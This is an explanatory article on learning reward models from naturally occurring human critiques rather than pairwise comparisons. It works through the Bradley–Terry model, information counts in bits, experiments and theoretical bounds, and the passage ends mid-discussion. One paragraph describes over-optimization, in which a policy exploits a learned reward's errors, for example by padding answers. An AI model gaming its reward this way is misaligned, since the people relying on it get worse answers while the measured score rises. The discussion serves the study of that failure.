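# Learning Reward Signals from Naturally Occurring Human Critiques Instead of Preference Comparisons

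## Comparisons, critiques and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward human judgment where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to the choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method became famous with ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several training stages, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first train a model to imitate good answers, and they add reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, whose solutions a program can check. Human comparisons still matter for much of what a program cannot check, and companies treat the comparisons they have collected as a competitive advantage.

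People usually judge work by commenting on it rather than by choosing between two answers on request. Programmers review each other's code, referees write reports on scientific papers, customers complain about products, and chatbot users type "that's wrong". People write enormous numbers of these comments for purposes other than training models, and many include reasons. Whether comments could replace or improve on comparisons depends on what a model can learn from them that it can't learn from choices, and on which people write them.

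### From a choice to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe for chat models at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, collected example answers from them, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model being trained to produce answers is called the *policy*. The rest of the procedure has four steps.

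1. The policy produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person reads them and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a *pairwise preference*. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.
3. Developers train a *reward model* on these records. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and its answer.
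4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person needs to read these answers.

Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy against it. Labellers preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model had learned mostly the judgment of the labellers and the researchers, rather than that of people at large.

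Comparisons won out over other kinds of feedback largely because they are easy to give. Most people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more readily than they can write a good one. They also come with a simple piece of mathematics, the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

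$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 would choose A. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95, and equal scores would give 50.

Training makes the recorded choices more probable under this formula. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so choosing B leads to a larger correction to the scores. After corrections on many thousands of pairs, the model can score answers no labeller has seen.

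The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so no particular score marks an answer as acceptable. One answer is chosen even when both are bad, and Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is often not a correct one. Labellers often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but most developers reduce this to a win or loss before training. Meta used the strength of preference for its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

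*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes learning a reward from human feedback as inference. The method assumes that people have a hidden reward function and that their feedback is evidence about it. Inferring the function requires a further assumption about how the reward produces the feedback. For pairwise choices, that assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Other kinds of feedback need their own assumptions, and a suitable one is hard to specify for free text.

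A reward model only estimates quality, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit errors in that estimate. *Over-optimization* means training a policy so hard against an imperfect reward that true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. For example, if labellers tended to like long, confident answers, the policy might learn to write them even when the extra length does not help anybody. Lambert reproduces an early Anthropic experiment that shows the effect. Researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for drifting too far from its starting point, which slows over-optimization but does not eliminate it. Replacing choices with critiques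 would not eliminate it either, as long as the result is still a learned score.

### One mistake, recorded in two ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when and why Paris got the Eiffel Tower. Answer A is a fluent paragraph explaining that the tower was the entrance to a world's fair, but it gives the wrong opening year, 1899. Answer B is short and rather dull, and it gives the correct year, 1889, without mentioning the fair.

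A labeller who knows the date will probably choose B, while one who doesn't may well choose A. Either way, the dataset gains one line recording which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. The two answers differ in date, length and tone, and the reward model can only learn which of these matters from other pairs that combine these features differently.

An editor who sees only answer A might write, "It opened in 1889, not 1899. The fair marked the centenary of the Revolution, so the year matters. Otherwise this is clear." This is a *critique*, free text in which someone explains what is wrong or right with a piece of work. Here the editor identifies the wrong year, corrects it, explains why it matters, and says the rest is clear.

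The comment also doesn't show whether the editor would rather publish A or B, or how much a wrong year should count against an otherwise good paragraph. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the degree of preference and the reasons behind it among the things that comparisons omit. A critique supplies reasons but may not supply the degree.

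Critiques have to be converted into a numerical signal before they can be used to train a reward model. The simplest option, mentioned by Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, is a classifier that sorts each comment into negative, neutral or positive. The editor's remark would be reduced to one of those labels, and the detail about 1889 would be lost. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) takes a more ambitious approach and treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where an option is more likely to be chosen if what it stands for has a higher reward. The set has two members in a comparison, while in language it contains everything the person might have said, and each remark stands for all the behaviors that would fit it. This covers both kinds of feedback, but an editor's possible remarks are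 much harder to list than two answers, and without the list the probabilities are hard to calculate.

Language models can replace the formula because they can read the comment and write comments themselves. A *generative reward model* writes an assessment of the answers before giving its verdict. Developers can train it with an *outcome reward*, which gives credit for reaching the same verdict as people, or add a *process reward*, which gives credit for the quality of the reasons. The difference matters because a model can easily guess the verdict when there are only two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) documents models that pick the right answer based on wrong or trivial objections.

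An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers in place of a person. It is typically told to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie, without being swayed by the length or order of the answers. Some prompts include a *rubric*, a list of criteria to check. Lambert puts the cost of one judgment below a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human preference. LLM judges also have flaws, such as favoring text they produced themselves.

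### Text, comparison and purpose

A comparison of critiques with preferences can easily change several things at once. For example, a chat user's complaint differs from a paid labeller's choice in format (text rather than a label), in the number of answers it concerns (one rather than two), and in purpose (getting a better answer rather than producing data). If a model trained on the complaints turns out better or worse, any of these differences could be responsible.

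Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers on human feedback, call feedback absolute if it concerns a single item and relative if it explicitly contrasts items in a shared context. A customer who calls a kettle slow surely has other kettles in mind, but the judgment still counts as absolute because nobody can tell from it which kettles those are.

A *naturally occurring critique* is one that people write for their own purposes, and an *elicited critique* is one that they write at a researcher's request, usually for pay. Metz and colleagues make a similar distinction between proactive feedback, which people offer unasked, and reactive feedback, which they give in response to a query. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) extract feedback from chat logs and also reserve the term "naturally occurring feedback" for spontaneous,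 unsolicited remarks. Their definitions would exclude peer review, since a journal editor asks for the report. But the referee writes the report to help decide whether to publish a paper, so it counts as naturally occurring here.

Whether critics were asked for feedback matters for a different reason, which is *selection bias*. A researcher who chooses the items knows how they were drawn. When critics choose them, the items that attract comment may be very different from the rest, and the people who comment may be very different from those who stay silent. Metz and colleagues give the example of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. Most users can ignore the buttons, so a click suggests a very good or a very bad answer, and silence might mean agreement. A referee assigned a paper has much less freedom to choose what to comment on, or whether to comment, than a customer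 reviewing a kettle, although both write for their own purposes.

The table sorts some common records, including several that do not fit neatly.

| Record | Text or label | One item or two | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's choice between two answers | Label | Two | Elicited |
| Chat user's complaint | Text | One | Naturally occurring |
| Star rating with a written review | Both | One | Naturally occurring |
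| Edit without a comment | Neither, only a changed text | Two, by implication | Naturally occurring |
| Paid annotator's reason for a choice | Text added to a label | Two | Elicited |
| Upvote | Label | One | Naturally occurring |

A star rating and the text that accompanies it record the same opinion. Anyone who trains a model on both should report how much it learned from each, because it could learn a good deal from the stars without using the text.

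A silent edit contains no criticism, but it shows where somebody thought the text could be better. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a special case of pairwise comparison in which the edited version wins. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction as the original and a change to it, which preserves the location of the fault. If an editor changed only the year in the Eiffel Tower paragraph, the two texts would differ by one digit, so length and tone could not confound the comparison. But editors also cut text for space or house style, and the pair looks the same whatever the motive.

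Paid annotators can also write critiques, so written feedback is not always naturally occurring. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a generative reward model on 60,000 pairwise preferences, 12,000 of which also have critiques derived from human annotators. Success with such data is evidence that critiques help, but not that unprompted critiques would help as much, since annotators follow instructions and cannot simply skip dull items.

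Upvotes are judgments of single items that researchers convert into comparisons. Jiang and colleagues describe preference datasets built from question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more upvotes is treated as the better one, even though readers may not have compared the two. Earlier answers also have more time to collect votes, so part of the apparent preference may reflect when an answer was posted.

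### Learning from criticism and learning to criticize

Some research on critiques uses people's criticism of a model's answers, or of similar work, to train the model that writes the answers, while other research trains the critic. The two are hard to tell apart from the papers' titles.

Much of the recent work belongs to the second project. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate critic model, which is meant to tell good answers from bad ones and give feedback that helps fix them. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reviews similar efforts, including MultiCritique, which gathers critiques from several model agents, and AutoMathCritique, which automatically generates comments on the individual steps of mathematical solutions. A critic can improve a great deal this way without training on any human comments. These results are useful, but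 they leave open how much models can learn from what people write.

Training critics and training policies can be combined. Researchers can train a critic on human critiques and then use its verdicts as the reward for a policy, so that the human comments influence the policy indirectly. They can also leave out the reward model and revise the policy's answers directly in response to comments, as some of the earliest work on written feedback did. Either method should be judged by whether the policy's answers improve, which a critic's high score on a benchmark for critics does not establish.

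## How much a critique tells compared with a choice

In information theory, a message is informative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty. The uncertainty in a reward model is about what people value, so a single word may give a lot of information, even though three pages of comment give none if they don't bear on anyone's values. Information is measured in *bits*. A message that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities gives one bit, and ruling out half of those that remain gives another.

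### Counting bits

Suppose a person who judges answers cares about exactly one of eight attributes, such as accuracy, brevity or tone, and each is equally likely. The learner needs 3 bits of information to identify the attribute, because eight possibilities must be halved three times to leave one. The person compares two answers, where A is better on four of the attributes and B is better on the other four. If they always pick the answer that is better on the attribute they care about, either choice eliminates four attributes and gives the learner 1 bit. No choice between two answers can give more than 1 bit on average, because it has only two possible outcomes.

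People also make mistakes. If the choice is right 80% of the time, the learner has to subtract its uncertainty about whether this particular choice was a mistake:

$$1 - \left(0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2}\right) = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose the person writes "I need the facts to be right" instead. That names the attribute and gives all 3 bits. If such comments are right only 60% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven attributes, the learner must subtract two amounts. One is its uncertainty about whether the comment is wrong (0.97 bits), and the other is its uncertainty about which of the seven is the true attribute if so:

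$$3 - 0.97 - 0.4\log_2 7 = 0.91 \text{ bits}$$

A critique that is wrong 40% of the time provides about three times as much information as a choice that is wrong 20% of the time.

Chaudhari and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a labeller marks a funny story about two people in a certain profession as inappropriate. The labeller may object to humor in general, to jokes about professions, or to putting individuals in funny stories, and could explain which in one sentence.

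Some evidence supports the 80% in the example. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired 31 experienced annotators to judge summaries of Reddit posts. In a check on ten posts, the annotators' choices matched the researchers' 81% of the time and each other's 70% of the time. These figures are consistent, since two annotators who are each right 81% of the time and err independently would agree on about 69% of pairs.

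The 60% is only a guess, and *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) hints that it may be too low. Its annotators agreed more often about specific kinds of error, such as wrong facts or missing information, than about which of two answers was better. But they worked from a list of three kinds of error, and people writing freely have no such list.

The amount of information in a comment depends heavily on how often we assume the comment is right. A comment that is right 80% of the time gives 1.72 bits, and one that is right 40% of the time gives 0.34. The amount also grows with the number of candidate attributes. With 64 candidates instead of eight, a comment that is right 60% of the time gives 2.64 bits, while the choice still gives 0.28.

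### The cost of a comment

Comments take longer to produce than choices. Chaudhari and colleagues put the ratio at three to one, citing Scheurer and colleagues, who timed their annotators on 200 posts. On average, a comparison took 61.5 seconds, a written comment took 182.5, and an ideal summary written from scratch took 195.5, so commenting saved little time over writing the summary. These averages exclude tasks that took less than 20 seconds or more than seven minutes. The comments averaged only about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so annotators presumably spent most of the time reading and thinking. The same annotator did all three tasks for a post, and the first task probably included the time spent reading the post.

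At these speeds, a minute of paid labor yields almost as much information from choices (0.27 bits) as from comments (0.30 bits) in the eight-attribute example. In the time it takes to write one comment, which provides 0.91 bits, an annotator could make three choices on pairs that split the attributes in three different ways, for a total of 0.83 bits.

Other timings favor comments more. In *MINT* (2023), people advising a language model on a task took 96 seconds per piece of advice, at an estimated cost of 90 cents. Annotators for *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), who judged feedback on stories and wrote their own, took a median of 82 seconds per example. Their comments averaged 56 characters, and they could write "n/a" if they saw nothing wrong. Neither paper reports how long comparisons would take on the same task. If a comment took 96 seconds and a choice still took 61.5, comments would give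 about twice as many bits per minute as choices. The ratio of three comes from one task and one group of annotators, and could easily differ for code or essays.

Much of the advantage of naturally occurring critiques is therefore that somebody has already written them. A developer who collects old code reviews pays for finding, cleaning and interpreting them, but not for the three minutes of writing. Even an existing comment that is right only 40% of the time gives slightly more information than a paid choice that is right 80% of the time. This comparison assumes the errors are scattered, which is doubtful when critics choose what to comment on.

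### Where the fault is and how to fix it

The example treats all bits as equally useful and covers only which attribute the person cares about. A reward model that has learned to score accuracy highly still has to detect the wrong year in a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower. An editor's comment can identify the error and give the correct year. Such a comment is weak evidence of the editor's values, since nearly everyone wants dates to be correct, but it is very useful to whoever has to fix the paragraph.

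A short comment often covers most of what the critic noticed. Scheurer and colleagues asked annotators for the single most important shortcoming of each summary, and in 92% of cases the annotators reported that their comment covered all the important shortcomings. If a critic makes no further complaints, that is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the summary was acceptable. Choosing one summary over another doesn't provide this evidence, because the preferred summary may still have many faults.

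Critiques can also show that both answers are bad, which a choice between them can't. A thumbs-down on each would show the same thing, so this benefit comes from judging each answer separately rather than from using text. An annotator could likewise mark where a fault is with a highlighter, and would need words only to explain why it is a fault and how to fix it.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

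However many comparisons a developer collects between responses to the same prompt, they cannot establish whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores. Suppose a reward model gives two poems written for one prompt scores of 2 and 1, and two medical answers to another prompt scores of 7 and 6. A developer could not conclude from the comparisons alone that the medical answers are better than the poems.

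*ResponseRank* (2025) adds that two items' scores are comparable only if comparisons in the training data link the items, directly or through similar items. A neural network will still score every item, because it generalizes from the features that different prompts share. But if people compared poems only with other poems, the difference between a poem's score and a medical answer's score is a by-product of training and doesn't reflect human judgment.

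The missing constant doesn't matter if a policy only has to find the best answer to each prompt, since adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't change which is highest. It does matter if a developer wants to reject all answers below some standard or find the prompts on which the policy does worst.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that adding a constant to a reward can change the best behavior in tasks of variable length, where an agent can decide when to stop, even though both rewards predict the same preferences. For example, a robot that loses one point per step in a maze should hurry to the exit. If every step earned two points more, the robot would gain a point per step and do best by never leaving. People who compare clips of equal length would make the same choices under either reward.

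Comparisons also hide differences between people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model, including that a single number determines preferences and that it doesn't matter which annotator is choosing, and notes that these assumptions often fail in real data. Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the detailed one. If the dataset does not identify the labellers, it looks the same as one from a population in which everyone picks the short answer 60% of the time. The reward model gives the short answer a lead of 0.41 points in both cases, even though the first population needs two kinds of answer and the second is nearly indifferent.

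With three equal-sized groups, there may be no sensible scores. If one group ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are the same for all three answers, even though no group considers them equally good.

Critiques partly solve both problems. Comments such as "too long" and "I wanted more detail" show that there are two groups, but a developer must still decide how much weight to give each. A remark such as "I would not publish this" is an absolute judgment, so it can supply the missing constant if people use the same standard.

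Critics generally do not judge on a common scale. Chaudhari and colleagues report that annotators often disagree when rating single items, and that the order in which they see the items can bias the results. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* cites research that people's praise also depends on what they expected, so an answer that impressed users of an early chatbot might annoy users of a later one. Critiques give absolute judgments, but these are not calibrated across critics. For example, "this is weak" may be one referee's mildest remark and another's harshest. Factual corrections such as "the year is wrong" avoid this problem because they mean the same from any critic.

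*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) presents a reward model that estimates both the average quality of each answer and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level or overall scale of the scores, but adding two calibrated absolute judgments of each answer, called anchors, is enough to determine both. To use critiques as anchors, a developer would first have to work out what each critic means by "weak", perhaps from the critic's other reviews.

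### Treating a remark as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan give a formula for treating a remark as a choice among everything the person might have said. Let $C$ be the set of options and $r$ the reward. A *grounding function* $\psi$ translates each option into the behavior it stands for, and a number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

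$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

If the options are two answers, each representing only itself, and $\beta$ is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a remark, the formula uses the average reward of all the behaviors that fit the remark.

The denominator contains the remarks the person did not make, and these can be informative. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but it should probably go somewhere else, because somebody who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic reasoning*. Similarly, an editor who corrects a date but not the tone has probably accepted the tone.

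This inference depends on guessing the options correctly, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that a wrong guess can make the learned reward worse. For example, "fine" is praise from a critic who only ever writes "fine" or "poor", but a complaint from one who often writes "superb". Similarly, if an editor's only job was to check dates, their silence about the tone doesn't mean they accepted it. With found critiques, the learner often can't tell what the critic was looking for.

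Jeon, Milli and Dragan also suggest choosing which kind of feedback to request by weighing the information expected from each kind against the burden of collecting it. In their simulations, it was best to request demonstrations of good behavior at first, then comparisons once the learner knew roughly what the person wanted.

The eight-attribute example behaves similarly. Once the learner has narrowed the attributes to two, a comment that is right 60% of the time gives only 0.38 bits, because it often names an attribute that has already been ruled out. Three choices between answers that separate the two remaining attributes together give 0.59 bits, if each choice is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. Comments are most useful while the learner knows little, and choices are better for the final adjustments.

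### An experiment with free-form teaching

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tested whether a machine can recover what someone values from ordinary remarks. They recruited 208 people online and paired them into 104 teams, each with a teacher and a learner. Each team played ten rounds. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's color determined whether it gained or lost points, and its shape determined how many, but only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher could type anything in a chat window, which produced 1,040 messages in total.

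The teachers used three kinds of feedback. Evaluative remarks, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptive remarks, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%, and imperative ones, such as "Top left would have been better", in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to evaluations as their partners improved.

Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners. The simplest, called the literal learner, has three steps.

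1. Standard software for detecting sentiment gives the remark a positive or negative number.
2. The learner works out which features the remark concerns. "Good job" concerns everything the robot has just collected, "top left" concerns the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" concerns only yellow.
3. The learner adjusts its estimate of each feature's value to account for the sentiment.

The sentiment $\zeta$ is roughly $f \cdot w$, where $f$ records the features the remark is about and $w$ their unknown values. The second learner adds two pragmatic rules, that a feature mentioned without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", is probably good, and that unmentioned features are probably not worth pursuing. The third learner is a small neural network trained on the messages from the human teams.

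A further 148 people taught these learners live. The table gives the average score over ten rounds as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human score, even though human learners could see their points after each round. In a separate test on stored messages, Sumers and colleagues gave the learners one kind of feedback at a time. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with descriptive remarks, 50.4 with evaluative ones and 31.7 with imperative ones. Descriptive remarks, which gave a reason, were more useful than praise or blame, as expected from counting bits. The literal learner scored only 40.6 with the descriptive remarks, so much of their value came from what the teachers implied but did not say.

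These conditions were very favorable. The teachers knew the correct values, earned a bonus if the learner did well, and commented on every round. They chose their own words, but the researchers had asked for the remarks. The game had so few colors and shapes that the researchers could list in advance the words people would use for them. Even so, the neural network misread descriptive remarks with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data but would be common in most criticism.

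### How much faster can a learner search?

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyze a more general situation in which a learner repeatedly tries an action, such as submitting an answer, and receives feedback in words. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1 that the learner never sees.

The learner is trying to find a *hypothesis*, a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback it would receive. For a film recommender, this might be a description of the user's tastes. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can work out the rewards implied by any hypothesis, for example by asking an LLM judge.

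The learner also has a *hypothesis verifier*, $\ell(a, o, \eta)$, which returns 0 if hypothesis $\eta$ is compatible with feedback $o$ on action $a$, and a penalty of up to 1 if it is not. If a player bets that a coin will land heads and the feedback is "match", the verifier rules out the hypothesis that the coin never lands heads. The coin could still be fair, but the feedback doesn't confirm that it is.

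The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how hard the problem is. Take a series of attempts, and suppose the learner has had feedback on all the earlier ones. The next attempt is predictable if all the hypotheses that still fit agree about its reward. Otherwise, it can still surprise the learner. The dimension is the length of the longest possible series in which every attempt can still surprise. More precisely, action $a$ is predictable from $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ satisfies

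$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2 \;\Rightarrow\; |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$$

Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the feedback that $a_i$ would receive if $\eta'$ were true, and $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could achieve on that feedback. The left side adds up how badly $\eta$ fits feedback generated by $\eta'$. The right side compares the rewards the two hypotheses predict for the new action. An older measure, the eluder dimension, uses rewards on both sides, but Xu and colleagues replace those on the left with feedback, which may contain more information.

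Their main example is a hidden solution of $L$ steps with $S$ options per step. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. With ten options and five steps, this is like a five-digit combination lock. The table shows how the dimension depends on the feedback. Its last column applies the earlier bit-counting to the first attempt, assuming all 100,000 combinations are equally likely.

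| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Bits from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $S \cdot L$ | 50 | 0.52 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 | 3.7 |
| The whole correct solution | Constant | 1 | 16.6 |

Suppose a learner has to guess a combination of digits. If the feedback is only "wrong", each failure rules out one combination, and the learner may have to try them all. If the feedback identifies the first mistake, the learner can find the digits in order, trying at most ten options for each. If the feedback corrects a mistake, the learner gets at least one digit per attempt, so the maximum number of attempts no longer depends on the number of options per digit. A full demonstration gives the learner the whole combination at once.

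Xu and colleagues also describe an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that conflict with the feedback. If the remaining hypotheses agree on a best action, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis left. Over $T$ attempts, the total reward it loses compared with always acting perfectly grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the dimension, apart from a term for the size of the hypothesis space, so the average loss per attempt shrinks toward zero. Because of the square root, cutting the dimension 2,000-fold, from 100,000 to 50, improves the guarantee by a factor of about 45.

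Another result is that when the verifier can always detect a difference in reward from the feedback, learning from the feedback is never harder, as measured by the dimension, than learning from the reward itself. But the dimension is not a lower bound on difficulty. If a critic states the best action and gives no clue to the value of the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one comment.

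Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, provide some evidence that language models behave as the theory suggests. They trained a small model on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, after which it still failed all four attempts at 29% of the training problems. They then showed the model its failed solutions with different kinds of feedback and asked it to try again. It solved 7% of these problems when told only that its solution was incorrect, and adding the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55%.

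The final answer doesn't show which step failed, though it rules out many wrong solutions and so should have helped by a simple count of bits. Another language model wrote the critiques, and only 60% of them were valid. A critic that can work through the problem may also pass on some of its mathematical skill, so part of the gain could come from that skill rather than from the use of words.

### Do real critics fit the theory?

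The guarantees depend on assumptions that hold easily for a combination lock. The first is that some hypothesis describes what the critic values and the learner can turn that description into scores. Some preferences are hard to put into words, and a phrase such as "clear but not condescending" leaves much to the judge's interpretation. Xu and colleagues show that moderate scoring errors are tolerable. If the scores are off by at most $\delta$, the learner may lose an extra $2\delta$ on each attempt while exploring. With an error of 0.05, that is a tenth of the maximum reward, and further feedback does not reduce it.

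The learner must also be able to interpret the feedback, which was a serious obstacle a few years ago. When Scheurer and colleagues told GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest model produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time. Current models follow such instructions far more reliably, but many comments are ambiguous even to people. "A bit dry" could be a complaint about vocabulary, a lack of examples, or length. A code reviewer's "same problem as last time" is meaningless without the earlier review. The verifier can misread individual comments, as long as its mistakes are not biased in one direction.

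The most doubtful assumption is that feedback is unbiased. In the theory, this means that the true hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well, on average, as any other. Random mistakes are harmless because they cancel out, but critics have many reasons to make systematic ones. They comment on faults that are easy to see, soften their criticism of colleagues, and ask for citations of their own work. People who volunteer reviews may also value different things from those who stay silent. Of the comments that Scheurer and colleagues collected, 77% concerned missing content and 16% concerned accuracy. The comments alone don't show whether the summaries mostly left things out or whether omissions are easier to spot than errors.

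In the eight-attribute example, suppose that people who care about something other than length name their true concern in 40% of comments and complain about length in the other 60%, because length is easy to notice. A learner that takes comments at face value will conclude that everyone cares about length, and more comments will make it more certain. Yet each comment gives 1.07 bits to a learner that accounts for this habit, which is more than the 0.91 bits from comments with scattered errors. Bits measure what a learner could extract if it accounted for the critic's biases, but nobody has measured those biases for most naturally occurring critiques.

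A small bias can also cause a much larger loss. Xu and colleagues allow the true hypothesis to fit worse than the best one by a small amount $\Delta$. The additional loss is then on the order of $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so a discrepancy of 0.01 can add a loss of around 0.1.

The theory also assumes that all the feedback comes from one fixed source and concerns the learner's own attempts at one problem. Individual referees and code reviewers have different standards, and most of their existing comments are about work the learner didn't produce. Pointing out the first wrong step in a stranger's proof does not narrow the search for the mistake in the policy's proof. The improvement from 100,000 to 50 therefore requires someone, or some model, to criticize the policy's own output. Old reviews can still show what reviewers care about, but the gain is closer to the few bits per comment in the eight-attribute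 example.

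## Preferences that people cannot put into words

The main argument for continuing to collect comparisons is that critics leave out much of what they value because they cannot put it into words. The argument has four steps.

1. People share preferences that they cannot state.
2. Their choices reveal those preferences anyway.
3. A critique contains only what its writer could state.
4. A model trained on critiques instead of choices therefore misses the unstated preferences.

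### Do people share preferences they cannot state?

Written rules omit much of what people rely on to make judgments. Food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not. The example comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) by Spangher, Huang and colleagues, who set out to measure unstated preferences in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humor.

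Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments that people had made for their own purposes. Some judgments came from gatekeepers, such as conferences that accept or reject papers. Others came from experts who pick a few winners from a large pool, or from crowds who vote, follow or cite. In each of the dataset's 42 tasks, a model has to predict which texts people favored. The main results cover the 28 tasks for which the researchers had all the models they needed.

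They compared three kinds of model.

1. The first uses only the results of computer programs, which might check whether code passes its tests or how long a text is.
2. The second also uses criteria stated in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. An LLM judge reads each text and scores it on each criterion.
3. The third, called the full model, learns from the texts themselves and people's judgments of them, so nobody has to say why one text did better than another.

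The *articulability gap* is the part of shared preference that a model can learn from people's choices but not from criteria stated in words. To calculate it, Spangher and colleagues used a standard measure called AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen favored text a higher score than a randomly chosen text that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of preference that words can express is then

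$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on stories in the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the programs and worded criteria reach 0.665 and the full model reaches 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the programs and criteria achieve 57% of the full model's gain (0.165/0.292), which leaves a gap of 43%. The table gives other examples.

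| What the model predicts | Programs | Programs and worded criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Whether an agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
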